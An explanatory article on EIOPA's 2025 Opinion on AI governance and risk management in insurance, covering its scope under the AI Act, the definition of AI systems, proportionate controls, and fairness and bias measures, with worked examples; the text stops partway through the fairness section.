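# EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI governance and risk management in insurance

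## What the Opinion is and which AI systems it covers

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) gives guidance on how the European Union's existing insurance law applies to artificial intelligence. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the EU agency in Frankfurt that works to make insurance supervision consistent across the member states. It issued the Opinion on 6 August 2025 and addressed it to the national authorities that supervise insurance, such as BaFin in Germany. The guidance concerns the firms they supervise, both insurers and the intermediaries who sell insurance. It covers only AI systems that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk.

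EIOPA based the Opinion on laws that mostly predate the wide use of AI in insurance. Solvency II, a 2009 directive with a later delegated regulation, sets insurers' capital requirements and obliges them to maintain a system of governance proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of their business. The 2016 Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), which covers the design and sale of insurance, requires firms to treat customers honestly and fairly and to run an approval process for their products. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation, requires financial firms to manage their information technology risks. In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) called the principles in insurance law "technologically neutral" and presented the Opinion as clarifying them without adding requirements.

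### From the 2021 expert report to the final text

EIOPA had worked on the subject for several years before issuing the Opinion. In 2018 it and the EU's other financial supervisory authorities reported on how financial institutions use big data, and in 2019 it reviewed data analytics in motor and health insurance. In June 2021 its expert group on digital ethics published a report on principles for governing AI. The examples in the Opinion's annex come from that report, but EIOPA stresses that they are illustrations, not prescriptions.

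The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It left most insurance uses of AI to the existing insurance rules, which supervisors in different countries could have read differently. EIOPA consulted on a draft of the Opinion from 12 February to 12 May 2025 and published the final text that August.

In EIOPA's May 2024 survey, 50% of responding insurers already used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance, according to the cost-benefit assessment that accompanied the Opinion, *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). A further 30% and 39%, respectively, expected to use it within three years. The insurers reported that they mostly used simpler, more explainable algorithms, usually with human oversight, and had developed most of their systems in-house. Non-life insurance is also where most pricing models fall under the Opinion.

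### How the AI Act sorts insurance systems

Under the AI Act, the rules for an AI system depend mainly on its intended purpose. Article 5 bans certain practices. Providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that deploy them must meet detailed requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. For some other systems, Article 50 requires only transparency, such as telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into none of these categories.

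The European Commission describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One concerns products covered by EU safety legislation. The other, which matters for insurers, is a list of uses in Annex III of the AI Act that includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance (point 5(c)). EIOPA left these systems out of the Opinion to avoid overlapping rules.

The boundary is less clear than the words "life and health" suggest. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), released for comment in May, would classify the main insurance uses as follows. The last column gives the consequence for the Opinion, assuming each system meets the AI Act's definition of AI.

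| Use of the AI system | High-risk in the Commission's draft? | Within the Opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing or assessing the risk of individuals in life and health insurance | Yes | No |
| The same for accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life insurance | Yes | No |
| Pricing or assessing risk in motor and home insurance | No | Yes |
| Pricing insurance-based investment products | No | Yes |
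| Checking health insurance claims and setting the amount to pay | No | Yes |
| Designing life insurance products without assessing individuals | No | Yes |
| Detecting fraud with a separate system | No | Yes |

Accident insurance is a non-life class under Solvency II, but the Commission's draft groups it with health insurance because it usually pays for medical treatment. The draft excludes insurance-based investment products, whose value depends at least partly on financial markets, from life insurance. Yet many of them are legally life insurance, and the draft uses Solvency II's list of life classes as its guide to what life insurance means. A firm that prices a savings policy with a death benefit therefore has some reason to be unsure whether the draft treats the policy as life insurance.

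Annex III expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, but not from its life and health insurance category. A life or health insurance pricing system with a fraud-detection feature therefore remains high-risk as a whole. A fraud detector falls outside the high-risk class, and so within the Opinion, only if it counts as a separate system.

Claims handling is perhaps the most debatable exclusion from the high-risk class, since a refused claim can hurt a customer more than a high premium. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges that claims systems might affect a person's enjoyment of health insurance, but it treats checking a claim as a different activity from assessing a risk. In *EIOPA Consultation*, its response to the draft Opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe had warned that non-life claims systems could have "life-altering financial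 consequences" and that AI in motor or home insurance might affect access to essential services. It asked whether such uses called for stricter governance. EIOPA kept all these uses within the Opinion and left each firm to account for the difference in stakes when assessing a system's impact.

The set of AI systems the Opinion covers can change. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk class if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Article 7 allows the Commission to amend the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. Paragraph 2.5 expressly makes the Opinion's scope subject to both provisions, so a system that leaves the high-risk class can come under the Opinion, and a system that joins the class is no longer covered.

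### What counts as an AI system

A model must also be an AI system in the first place. EIOPA adopted the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break into seven elements:

1. The system runs on machines.
2. Its design gives it some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
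4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are, for example, predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Several of these elements exclude few systems. Adaptiveness is optional. Autonomy is required, but the Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it produces an output from manually entered data without a human controlling or exactly specifying that output. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends mostly on inference. Software that follows only rules written by people does not meet this requirement, but machine learning does, including supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers and applies the pattern to new cases.

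Paragraph 42 of the guidelines contains an exception that is very important to insurers, and EIOPA reproduced it in a footnote to the Opinion. The exception excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it accepts many years of established use as a sign that a model stays within that limit.

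The exception is awkwardly worded. Read literally, it covers systems that speed up or approximate regression, and leaves the status of ordinary regression models unstated. The reason given for it makes more sense if regression itself is outside the definition, and insurers have tended to read it that way. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning group, rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. It argues that the AI Act covers logistic regression when authorities use it to make decisions about people, for example on eligibility for public benefits. Its argument relies on the Commission's own test, which excludes self-adjustment that improves computing performance but not adjustment of the model that makes the decisions. The guidelines cannot settle the dispute, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret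 the Act authoritatively.

### Cases at the boundary

The generalised linear model is the most important case, because insurers have long used it to set prices. In a typical version, the logarithm of a customer's expected claims cost μ is a weighted sum of rating factors:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Here the x's describe the customer or the insured object, and the computer estimates the β's from past claims. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. Suppose the base cost is €300, being under 25 multiplies it by 1.4, and living in a rural area multiplies it by 0.9. The expected cost for a rural customer under 25 is then 300 × 1.4 × 0.9 = €378, and anyone can see what each factor contributed.

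Linear and logistic regression are both generalised linear models. The versions that insurers use for the number and size of claims are similar and have an equally long history, so the Commission's reasoning should cover them too. On that reading, a conventional motor pricing model is not an AI system, and the Opinion does not apply to it. But there is a reasonable argument that it is an AI system, because estimating its coefficients from past claims fits the Commission's own description of supervised learning. The guidelines also rule out any automatic list of which systems count as AI, so a firm cannot rely on the model's name alone.

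A gradient-boosted pricing model is much easier to classify, because it is machine learning by any reading of the guidelines. The computer builds the model by adding small decision trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The final price may depend on hundreds of trees and on interactions between factors that no actuary specified. The Opinion covers such a model in motor or home insurance, but not in individual life or health insurance, where it is high-risk.

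A linear model tuned by machine learning may or may not count as an AI system. If the machine learning only speeds up the estimation and leaves the results much the same, the exception in paragraph 42 fits the model well. If it chooses the rating factors or finds the age bands that determine what customers pay, it shapes the pricing decision, and the case for calling the model an AI system is strong. EIOPA seems to share this view. Paragraph 3.26 of the Opinion mentions "complex AI systems" used only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, as one way for firms to keep their pricing explainable. The Opinion would then cover the tuning system, but EIOPA did not specify whether it also covers the resulting linear model.

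Whether an insurer's recruitment tool is high-risk depends on what it does. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for recruiting and selecting staff, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk and outside the Opinion, even when the employer is an insurer. Confusingly, the Opinion's own annex illustrates a fairness metric with an insurer that uses AI to scan CVs. The Actuarial Association of Europe had asked EIOPA to remove high-risk uses from its documentation examples because they might mislead firms about the scope, and the CV example could mislead them in the same way. The Commission's draft exempts a tool that only schedules interviews from the high-risk class, but the tool may still fall outside the Opinion, which covers AI in the "insurance value chain", because hiring is not obviously part of that chain.

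In their consultation response, the actuaries asked EIOPA to confirm that traditional generalised linear models fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, noting that most people already took this view. They also asked what applies when such a model is part of a more complex or partly automated system. EIOPA did not decide which models the definition covers. In paragraph 2.10 it referred to the Commission's guidelines, noted that the AI Office might clarify the definition further, and added that insurance law requires adequate and proportionate governance of mathematical models "regardless of whether they are considered AI systems or not".

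This answer is reasonable for a motor insurer. If its pricing model is an AI system, the Opinion explains what supervisors expect, and if it is not, the same insurance laws still require sensible controls. The answer helps a life insurer much less, because the definition of an AI system determines whether its pricing model is subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, and good governance under Solvency II does not change how the model is classified.

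This is why the actuaries kept pressing the point with the Commission. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarised the association's position in July 2026. The association wanted the Commission to confirm that generalised linear models, generalised additive models (which allow curved effects), Cox models (which estimate the time until an event such as death) and mortality tables are not AI systems. It also proposed basing classification on autonomy and human oversight instead of statistical complexity. Under the Commission's current reading, the second proposal would achieve little by itself, and less than the explicit exemption, because a pricing model that calculates a premium from a customer's details already has enough autonomy to qualify.

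### The 2026 change of dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including life and health pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU delayed the duties because technical standards and the national authorities that enforce the rules were not in place on time.

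Because of the delay, an AI system that prices life or health insurance for individuals is subject to neither the Opinion's guidance nor the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. EIOPA excluded these systems in August 2025 even though the Act's classification rules in Article 6 did not yet apply. This counts against the argument that the Opinion should cover them in the meantime because no system is high-risk until those rules apply. EIOPA was then accepting a gap of about a year, which the postponement has extended to almost 28 months.

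The gap will last longer for some models. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A life insurer that puts a pricing model into service in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties. The Opinion would not cover the model either, because it would still belong to a high-risk category.

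EIOPA stated in paragraph 2.6 that Solvency II and the IDD apply to all AI systems in insurance, including those outside the Opinion, and data protection law applies as well. A national supervisor can still ask a life insurer how it governs a pricing model. However, the supervisor has no EIOPA guidance on how to apply those laws to that model, although the Opinion interprets the same provisions for motor insurance.

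The regulation also changed the AI literacy duty, one of the few AI Act provisions that EIOPA listed in paragraph 2.5 as applying to systems within the Opinion. AI literacy means that staff understand the systems they work with. Article 4 of the AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure a sufficient level of it. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. An insurer must therefore still make an effort to train the people who use its claims software. The transparency duties that paragraph 2.5 also mentions were not part of the long postponement, and the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that they have applied since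 2 August 2026.

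## Its basis in insurance law, and how controls are scaled to risk

EIOPA issued the Opinion under Article 29(1)(a) of its founding regulation, which requires it to help build a common supervisory culture. An opinion is one of the weaker instruments available for this, and national supervisors don't have to say whether they will follow it. When EIOPA issues guidelines under Article 16 of the same regulation, supervisors must make every effort to comply and must report within two months whether they will.

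The Opinion does not bind firms either. EIOPA noted in its cost-benefit assessment that insurers have to comply with the framework their national supervisor applies under EU or national law, even though parts of the Opinion describe what supervisors expect of them. To penalise a motor insurer for a badly governed pricing model, the German supervisor, BaFin, would need to show a breach of insurance law, not just a departure from the Opinion. In practice, the Opinion matters earlier, when a supervisor decides what to ask a firm about its models and whether the answers are good enough.

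### The provisions behind the six areas

EIOPA grouped its expectations into six areas and began each by citing the provisions it was interpreting. Article 41 of Solvency II on governance, Article 25 of the IDD on product approval, and Articles 4 to 6 of DORA on IT risk support the framework as a whole. The table shows the more specific provisions. "DR" stands for the delegated regulation under each directive, which is 2015/35 for Solvency II and 2017/2358 for the IDD.

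| Area | Solvency II | IDD | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | – | Art. 17: honest, fair and professional conduct | – |
| Data governance | Art. 82: data for technical provisions; DR Art. 260(1)(a)(ii): data for underwriting and reserving | DR Art. 6(1): product testing | – |
| Documentation and records | DR Art. 258(1)(i): orderly records | DR Art. 9: records of product approval | – |
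| Transparency and explainability | DR Art. 258(1)(h): reliable information systems | Art. 20(1): comprehensible product information; DR Art. 8: choice of distribution channels | – |
| Human oversight | Art. 46: internal control; DR Art. 258(2): control, audit and outsourcing policies | DR Art. 7: product monitoring and review | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Art. 46: internal control; DR Art. 258(1)(j) and (3): information security | – | Arts. 6–10: IT risk management; Arts. 11(4), 11(6) and 12: business continuity |

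These provisions do not all apply to the same firms. Solvency II governs insurers, not brokers, and the IDD's product rules mostly apply to whoever designs the policy. A broker that runs a customer chatbot but designs no policies must treat its customers fairly under Article 17 of the IDD, but none of the provisions in the data row clearly applies to it.

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations, asked EIOPA in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) to make clear which law each expectation came from. EIOPA kept the draft's format, listing the laws at the start of each area and then setting out its expectations without linking them to specific laws.

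### Whether the Opinion adds requirements

EIOPA had already said in its draft, the *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), that it was setting no new requirements. Insurance Europe doubted that the text matched this statement, and warned that the frequent use of "should" could turn expectations into obligations. It wanted EIOPA to delete anything the cited laws did not explicitly cover, or at least label it a suggestion.

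EIOPA replied in paragraphs 2.8 and 2.9 of the final text. In paragraph 2.8, it repeats that the Opinion sets no new requirements and does not extend the AI Act's high-risk duties to all AI in insurance, and adds that the scope of the insurance laws is unchanged. In paragraph 2.9, it describes the Opinion as guidance on interpreting existing provisions and allows firms to build the principles into the risk management frameworks they already have.

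The insurers had asked EIOPA to separate legal requirements from suggestions, but it did not, and "should" remains throughout. EIOPA softened some passages, changing "shall develop" to "should develop" in paragraph 3.5 and "should be kept" to "could be kept" in the annex's examples of records. It also strengthened the wording on board members, who "should be responsible" for a firm's use of AI in the draft and "are responsible" for it in the final version.

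The claim that the Opinion adds no new requirements is most convincing for record-keeping. Insurers must already keep orderly records of their business, and AI is now part of that business. BETTER FINANCE, a federation that represents savers and policyholders, took this view. Commain argued in *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation on the Opinion* that documenting AI systems is "merely the logical extension of existing legislation to new processes".

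The claim is harder to defend for data. Article 82 of Solvency II requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside to pay claims. The strictness makes sense there, because an insurer whose data omits some large past claims may set aside too little to pay future ones. But in paragraph 3.19 EIOPA expects the same three qualities of the data used to train and test any AI system within the Opinion's scope, including a customer chatbot that plays no part in calculating technical provisions.

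Article 260 of the delegated regulation closes part of this gap. It requires policies on the quality of data used in underwriting as well as reserving, which supports the expectation for a pricing model. For the chatbot, EIOPA has to rely on the general duties of sound governance and fair treatment. A supervisor could well use those duties against an insurer whose chatbot had learned from outdated policy terms. But they do not explicitly require complete training data, and it is hard to say what "complete" would mean for a chatbot built on a general-purpose language model.

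EIOPA has extended Article 82's data quality standard by analogy, but in a milder form. Firms may apply it in proportion to risk, and may document and address the limitations of their data. The Actuarial Association of Europe had asked EIOPA to align its varying descriptions of data quality with Article 82 or explain the differences. The final wording is more consistent, which makes the link to Article 82 clearer.

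As EIOPA says, the Opinion creates no legal duties, but it could still increase firms' compliance costs. EIOPA acknowledged this in its cost-benefit assessment but expected the effect to be limited because firms already had to comply with the underlying laws.

### The two steps

A firm starts by assessing the impact of each AI system within the Opinion's scope. The assessment can be simple if the firm expects minimal impact, but should be more thorough if it expects a greater impact. This is slightly circular, since the firm must roughly estimate the impact before it knows how carefully to assess it.

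Paragraphs 3.3 and 3.4 list the criteria. The customer criteria are the scale and sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected (including vulnerable customers), the system's autonomy, whether customers deal with it directly, and how badly it could harm an individual, for example through discrimination. The insurance-specific criteria include whether underwriting requires certain personal data, such as age, and whether the line of business is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. The prudential criteria cover the firm's business continuity, financial position, legal obligations and reputation.

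Several of these criteria were not in the draft. The actuaries had suggested adding vulnerable customers, and Insurance Europe had suggested distinguishing customer-facing from internal uses. EIOPA added both. The insurers also wanted different expectations for generative AI and for firms that only deploy a system, but EIOPA did not make either distinction a criterion.

The firm then chooses measures in proportion to the impact, across all six areas. For a system with little impact, EIOPA's expectations are "very limited". Measures can also compensate for one another. If a system processes images, video or text and nobody can fully explain its output, the firm may rely more on data governance or human oversight. In the final text, EIOPA added the condition that there must be no suitable alternative to the system.

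### Three systems at one motor insurer

EIOPA did not include a worked example, but a hypothetical one makes the criteria easier to understand. An insurer sells motor liability cover, which is compulsory in the EU. It uses a language model to summarise documents for staff, a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and a gradient-boosted model to set premiums.

| Criterion | Document summariser | Customer chatbot | Pricing model |
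|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal reports with little personal data | Customers' questions and policy details | Details and claims histories of all policyholders |
| Customers affected | None directly | Everyone who uses it, including vulnerable customers | Everyone who asks for a quote |
| Autonomy | Staff read the output before using it | Answers without prior review | Sets premiums automatically |
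| Possible harm to an individual | Very little | Wrong answer about cover or claims | Discriminatory or unaffordable premium |
| Insurance-specific criteria | Little relevance | Answers concern compulsory cover | Uses age to price compulsory cover |
| Prudential criteria | Little effect if it fails | Reputation and duty to inform customers | Premium income and solvency |
| Plausible overall impact | Low | Medium | High |

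The ratings in the last row are only a convenience, as EIOPA set no classes or thresholds.

For the summariser, a short policy on which documents staff may upload and a reminder to check the original would probably be enough. But the risk rating depends on how the tool is used. If claims handlers started using it on the medical reports of injured drivers, the data would be sensitive, and a diagnosis missing from the summary could reduce someone's compensation. The insurer would have to assess the system again, because EIOPA's criterion for internal uses covers only those that don't involve decisions with a direct impact on customers.

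The chatbot needs more controls. The insurer could restrict it to topics on which the insurer has tested its answers, pass complaints and disputed claims to staff, and review a sample of conversations. These controls would have to compensate for the fact that nobody can fully explain why a language model gave a particular answer. The condition about alternatives still matters. If customers mostly want to find a claims form, a simple menu might be enough, and the insurer should have a reason for using a language model instead.

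The pricing model needs the most thorough assessment and the strongest controls because an error in it affects the whole portfolio. If adequate premiums would total €200 million and the model sets them 3% too low, the insurer collects €6 million less for the same risks. A lack of explainability would also be hardest to justify here, because the model does not process images, video or text, and a conventional generalised linear model is a suitable alternative. The insurer should therefore expect to explain its prices as well as test and monitor the model.

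### Proportionate to the firm's size or to the harm?

The Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA what controls should be proportionate to. Under Solvency II, proportionality depends on the nature, scale and complexity of an insurer's operations, while in EIOPA's earlier work on digital ethics it depended on the risk of harm to people. The association gave the example of a small insurer with limited operations whose AI claims system could materially affect policyholders' lives. In that case, it is unclear whether the insurer's size or the system's effect should determine the controls.

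One argument for scaling controls to an insurer's size is that a small insurer has to spread the fixed cost of governance over fewer policies. Insurance Europe asked EIOPA to put more emphasis on the burden for small and medium-sized companies. It also pointed out that the IDD uses a different measure, the nature of the insurance product. The argument for scaling controls to potential harm is that a customer whose claim is wrongly refused loses just as much whatever the insurer's size.

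EIOPA scales controls mostly to the harm an AI system could cause. In the draft, EIOPA told firms to consider the "nature, scale, and complexity" of the AI use case, applying Solvency II's phrase about a firm's operations to a single system. Insurance Europe called the criterion "vague and undefined". The final text refers to the impact assessment instead, so the small insurer in the actuaries' example would need serious controls on its claims system.

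A firm's size still has some influence, because the number of customers affected is now a criterion. A claims system for 5,000 policyholders scores lower on that criterion than one for 5 million, but EIOPA did not specify how to weigh this against the harm to each person. The most sensible reading is that severe harm to individuals is enough to require strong controls, while the firm's size affects how it organises them. Paragraph 3.31 fits this reading because it allows a firm to outsource some oversight functions but not the responsibility.

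The longer list of criteria partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but it has no weights or thresholds, so two insurers could rate the same chatbot differently and both defend the result. Insurance Europe also argued that almost any system affecting customers could affect their right to non-discrimination, and that this criterion would therefore make all such systems high-risk. This overstates the problem, because the criterion concerns how serious the potential effect is, and no single criterion automatically puts a system in a higher class.

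BETTER FINANCE worried that firms would underrate risks. Commain wanted them to carry out and document a proper assessment before treating a system as "low risk", because seemingly trivial internal uses can end up disrupting services to customers. EIOPA adopted part of this. Firms should assess every system within scope and document their general approach to AI, but EIOPA did not expressly ask them to record the assessment of each low-impact system. The annex lists the impact assessment only among the records for higher-risk uses. This is a weakness, because a supervisor can hardly check whether a firm has underrated a system without seeing its reasoning, and even a one-page record would help.

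### Why EIOPA chose general principles

In its cost-benefit assessment, EIOPA considered writing detailed guidance for particular uses, such as chatbots or motor pricing. This could have reduced the vagueness, but EIOPA rejected it for the time being. It reasoned that legislation already covered these uses, and that guidance for each would take extensive resources and appear only gradually, leaving customers exposed in the areas that came last. Detailed rules could also be expensive for firms to implement. General principles would apply to every use at once and could adapt as the technology changed.

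The assessment acknowledges that general measures may not be detailed enough for some uses, so firms could put AI systems on the market without sufficient governance. Uncertainty about which measures a particular use requires could also discourage investment and create unequal conditions of competition. EIOPA had listed much the same problems as consequences of doing nothing, so by its own account the Opinion reduces them but does not remove them. The assessment is entirely qualitative and does not estimate how large any of these problems might be.

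EIOPA also listed supervisors' ability to tailor their activities to their own markets as a benefit, but this could conflict with the Opinion's main purpose, which is consistent supervision. Some tailoring is compatible with consistency, but the Opinion will have achieved little of that purpose if one supervisor expects a written assessment of every chatbot and another does not.

### What supervisors have done since

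There is little public evidence so far that national supervisors, including those in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Italy and France, have changed their practice because of the Opinion. *Integrating AI Systems*, a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, names the Central Bank of Ireland as one of the addressees, but this does not commit the bank to any action. Germany had similar guidance before the Opinion. The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed to BaFin's June 2021 principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making.

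National arrangements for the AI Act could make supervision less consistent. Insurance Europe warned that some countries planned to give oversight of the Act to their data protection authority or another body instead of the insurance supervisor. An insurer in one of those countries could answer to one authority for its life insurance pricing model and another for its motor pricing model.

EIOPA's *Third IDD application report* (2026), published on 30 March 2026, used two surveys of national supervisors. It covers 2024 and 2025, so most of the period came before the Opinion. In its summary, EIOPA (2026) acknowledged that the IDD does not comprehensively regulate digital channels or give detailed guidance on AI-based advice, and said the rules could be clarified.

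*EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026), a newsletter article on the findings, describes considerable practical problems. Article 10 of the IDD requires distributors and their employees to have adequate knowledge, skills and good repute, which software cannot have. Companies outside the EU can, without a licence, offer AI tools that advise European customers. Supervisors also struggle to investigate what a chatbot told a customer, because answers vary between models and over time, and a screenshot is sometimes the only evidence.

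These findings show a limit of the Opinion's approach. Although EIOPA can interpret a general duty of fair treatment to cover a chatbot, it cannot interpret a test of good repute in a way that lets software pass. It is also unsettled when a chatbot's activity counts as selling insurance. On 21 August 2025, two weeks after the Opinion, EIOPA (2025) received a question about the role of publicly accessible AI chatbots in insurance distribution, and forwarded it to the European Commission.

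Pricing is easier to supervise because a supervisor can examine the results without understanding the model. The Dutch markets authority, the AFM, found that almost half of non-life insurers earned higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones, and BaFin found similar patterns in Germany, as Lehtmets reports. Supervisors can use such findings whether or not AI set the prices.

*Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) describes EIOPA's survey of insurers on generative AI, including their governance and risk management. Lehtmets reports that 65% of participating insurers used generative AI, but 64% of the use cases were in the back office, and 75% of the customer-facing ones were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Many of the harder cases for supervisors have therefore not yet reached customers on any scale.

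On 31 July 2026 EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities markets issued the joint *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They warn that the most advanced AI models can rapidly find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems, and encourage financial firms to get better at preventing, detecting and managing these risks. According to a Polish trade press report, Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026), the three authorities want firms and national supervisors to use the statement as a basis for dialogue. The statement adds to the Opinion's expectations on cybersecurity, but it is not the more detailed guidance on particular insurance uses that EIOPA envisaged in paragraph 4.3.

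From August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication, EIOPA will review how consistently national supervisors supervise. It did not specify how it would measure consistency. One informative test would be to give several supervisors the same chatbot or pricing model and compare the controls they expect. If the review starts on time, it will begin about four months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to life and health insurance pricing.

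## Fairness, bias and the data behind a model

EIOPA derives its fairness expectations from the duty in the Insurance Distribution Directive to act in customers' best interests. It expects firms to put customers' interests first throughout an AI system's life, train the system on suitable data, monitor its results and give customers a way to complain. Firms should also write ethics and fairness into their policies and train the relevant staff.

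### From "free of bias" to "reasonable efforts"

In paragraph 3.13 of the draft, EIOPA described the data for training and testing AI systems as "accurate, complete, representative and free of bias". In paragraph 3.18, it repeated "free of bias" but then told firms to assess and correct potential biases, which would be unnecessary if the data had none.

Insurance Europe called bias-free data unrealistic, partly because a firm may discover a bias only after the model has run. It wanted EIOPA to delete the reference to such data or at least limit it to "unwanted bias". The Actuarial Association of Europe proposed instead that firms show they had taken reasonable steps to identify and mitigate bias, including by correcting the model. Even Commain, writing for policyholders, accepted that bias-free data are often hard to obtain.

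In the final text, EIOPA dropped the phrase "free of bias" and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" to remove biases. It kept the standard borrowed from Article 82 of Solvency II that data should be complete (for example, with enough history), accurate (without material errors) and appropriate for their purpose.

Fraud detection shows why the change was sensible. An insurer knows only about the frauds its investigators have found. If they examined claims from one district more closely, the records will show more fraud there, and a model trained on those records will rate that district's customers as more likely to commit fraud. The insurer cannot tell from the records alone how many frauds the investigators missed elsewhere. A reasonable effort might be to investigate a random sample of claims from every district and compare the results.

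EIOPA also dropped the word "representative" from the draft, perhaps because Article 82 does not use it. This change is more doubtful, because ten years of accurate motor claims may include very few from electric cars, and a model trained on them could price those cars badly. A supervisor could still argue that such data are not "appropriate", but "representative" covered the problem directly.

Commain wanted a limit on how imperfect data could be before a firm should abandon the system, but EIOPA set none. It expects firms to remove biases in line with their own policies, so a firm with an undemanding policy has less to do. It also left "bias" undefined, although the word can mean either a systematic error or an unfair disadvantage. For example, higher premiums for young drivers may accurately reflect their claims but still seem unfair to them.

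### When a permitted factor stands in for a forbidden one

Deleting a forbidden characteristic from the data does not prevent discrimination if other factors reveal that characteristic. EIOPA defines proxy discrimination as inferring a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, that a firm may not use from one considered legitimate, such as location. Firms should make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies.

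EIOPA says a firm should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies its use and the use is appropriate and necessary. This test comes from the European Commission's guidelines on the Test-Achats judgment, the 2011 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the EU stopped insurers from setting different premiums for men and women. In the Commission's examples, a motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not base the price on a driver's height or weight, since men are commonly taller and heavier.

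Some invented figures help to explain the difference. Suppose that expected claims are €400 for men and €300 for women, whatever their height. If 80% of tall drivers and 20% of short drivers are men, the averages are:

Tall: 0.8 × €400 + 0.2 × €300 = €380

Short: 0.2 × €400 + 0.8 × €300 = €320

A model without data on sex would estimate that tall drivers cost €60 more, although height makes no difference among men or among women. If larger engines lead to costlier accidents for both sexes, however, engine size measures something about the risk itself, and the insurer has a reason to use it that is unrelated to sex.

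Location is harder to judge because a postcode may predict ethnicity as well as theft and traffic accidents. Pricing by risk is a legitimate aim, and using the postcode may be an appropriate means, but whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives. If local theft rates and traffic density predict claims equally well and reveal less about ethnicity, the insurer will struggle to justify using the full postcode. A gradient-boosted model makes this harder to assess because it can combine several harmless-looking factors into an unintended proxy for ethnicity.

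### Five measures of fairness

In Annex I, EIOPA lists five measures that firms can use to check the results of higher-risk systems. The table shows how they apply to a motor insurer's fraud detector, where the favourable outcome is that the insurer does not flag a claim for investigation.

| Measure | What should be equal | For the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each group's rate of favourable outcomes | The same share of claims flagged in each group |
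| Calibration | Positive and negative predictive values | Flags equally likely to be correct in each group, and likewise for unflagged claims |
| Equalised odds | True positive and true negative rates | The same share of frauds caught and of honest claims left alone |
| Equalised opportunities | Error rates for the favourable outcome only | The same share of honest claims left alone |
| Individual fairness | Treatment of similar individuals | The same result for claims that are alike in relevant respects |

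The definition of calibration is a little unusual. Statisticians often call equal predictive values "predictive parity" and call a model calibrated if, for example, 30% of the claims it rates as 30% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent.

Fairness measures can conflict even when a fraud detector works equally well for everyone. For example, suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent in group A and 50 in group B. In both groups, the detector catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones.

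| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 50 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 950 |
| Frauds caught | 80 | 40 |
| Honest claims flagged | 90 | 95 |
| All flags | 170 | 135 |
| Share of claims flagged | 17.0% | 13.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 30% |

Equalised odds and equalised opportunities both hold. Demographic parity fails because the insurer flags more of group A's claims. Calibration also fails, because a flagged customer is honest 70% of the time in group B but 53% of the time in group A.

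No fine-tuning can remove the conflict while the groups have different fraud rates. If *p* is a group's fraud rate, *t* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of honest claims flagged, then:

Share of claims flagged = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

Share of flags that are correct = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

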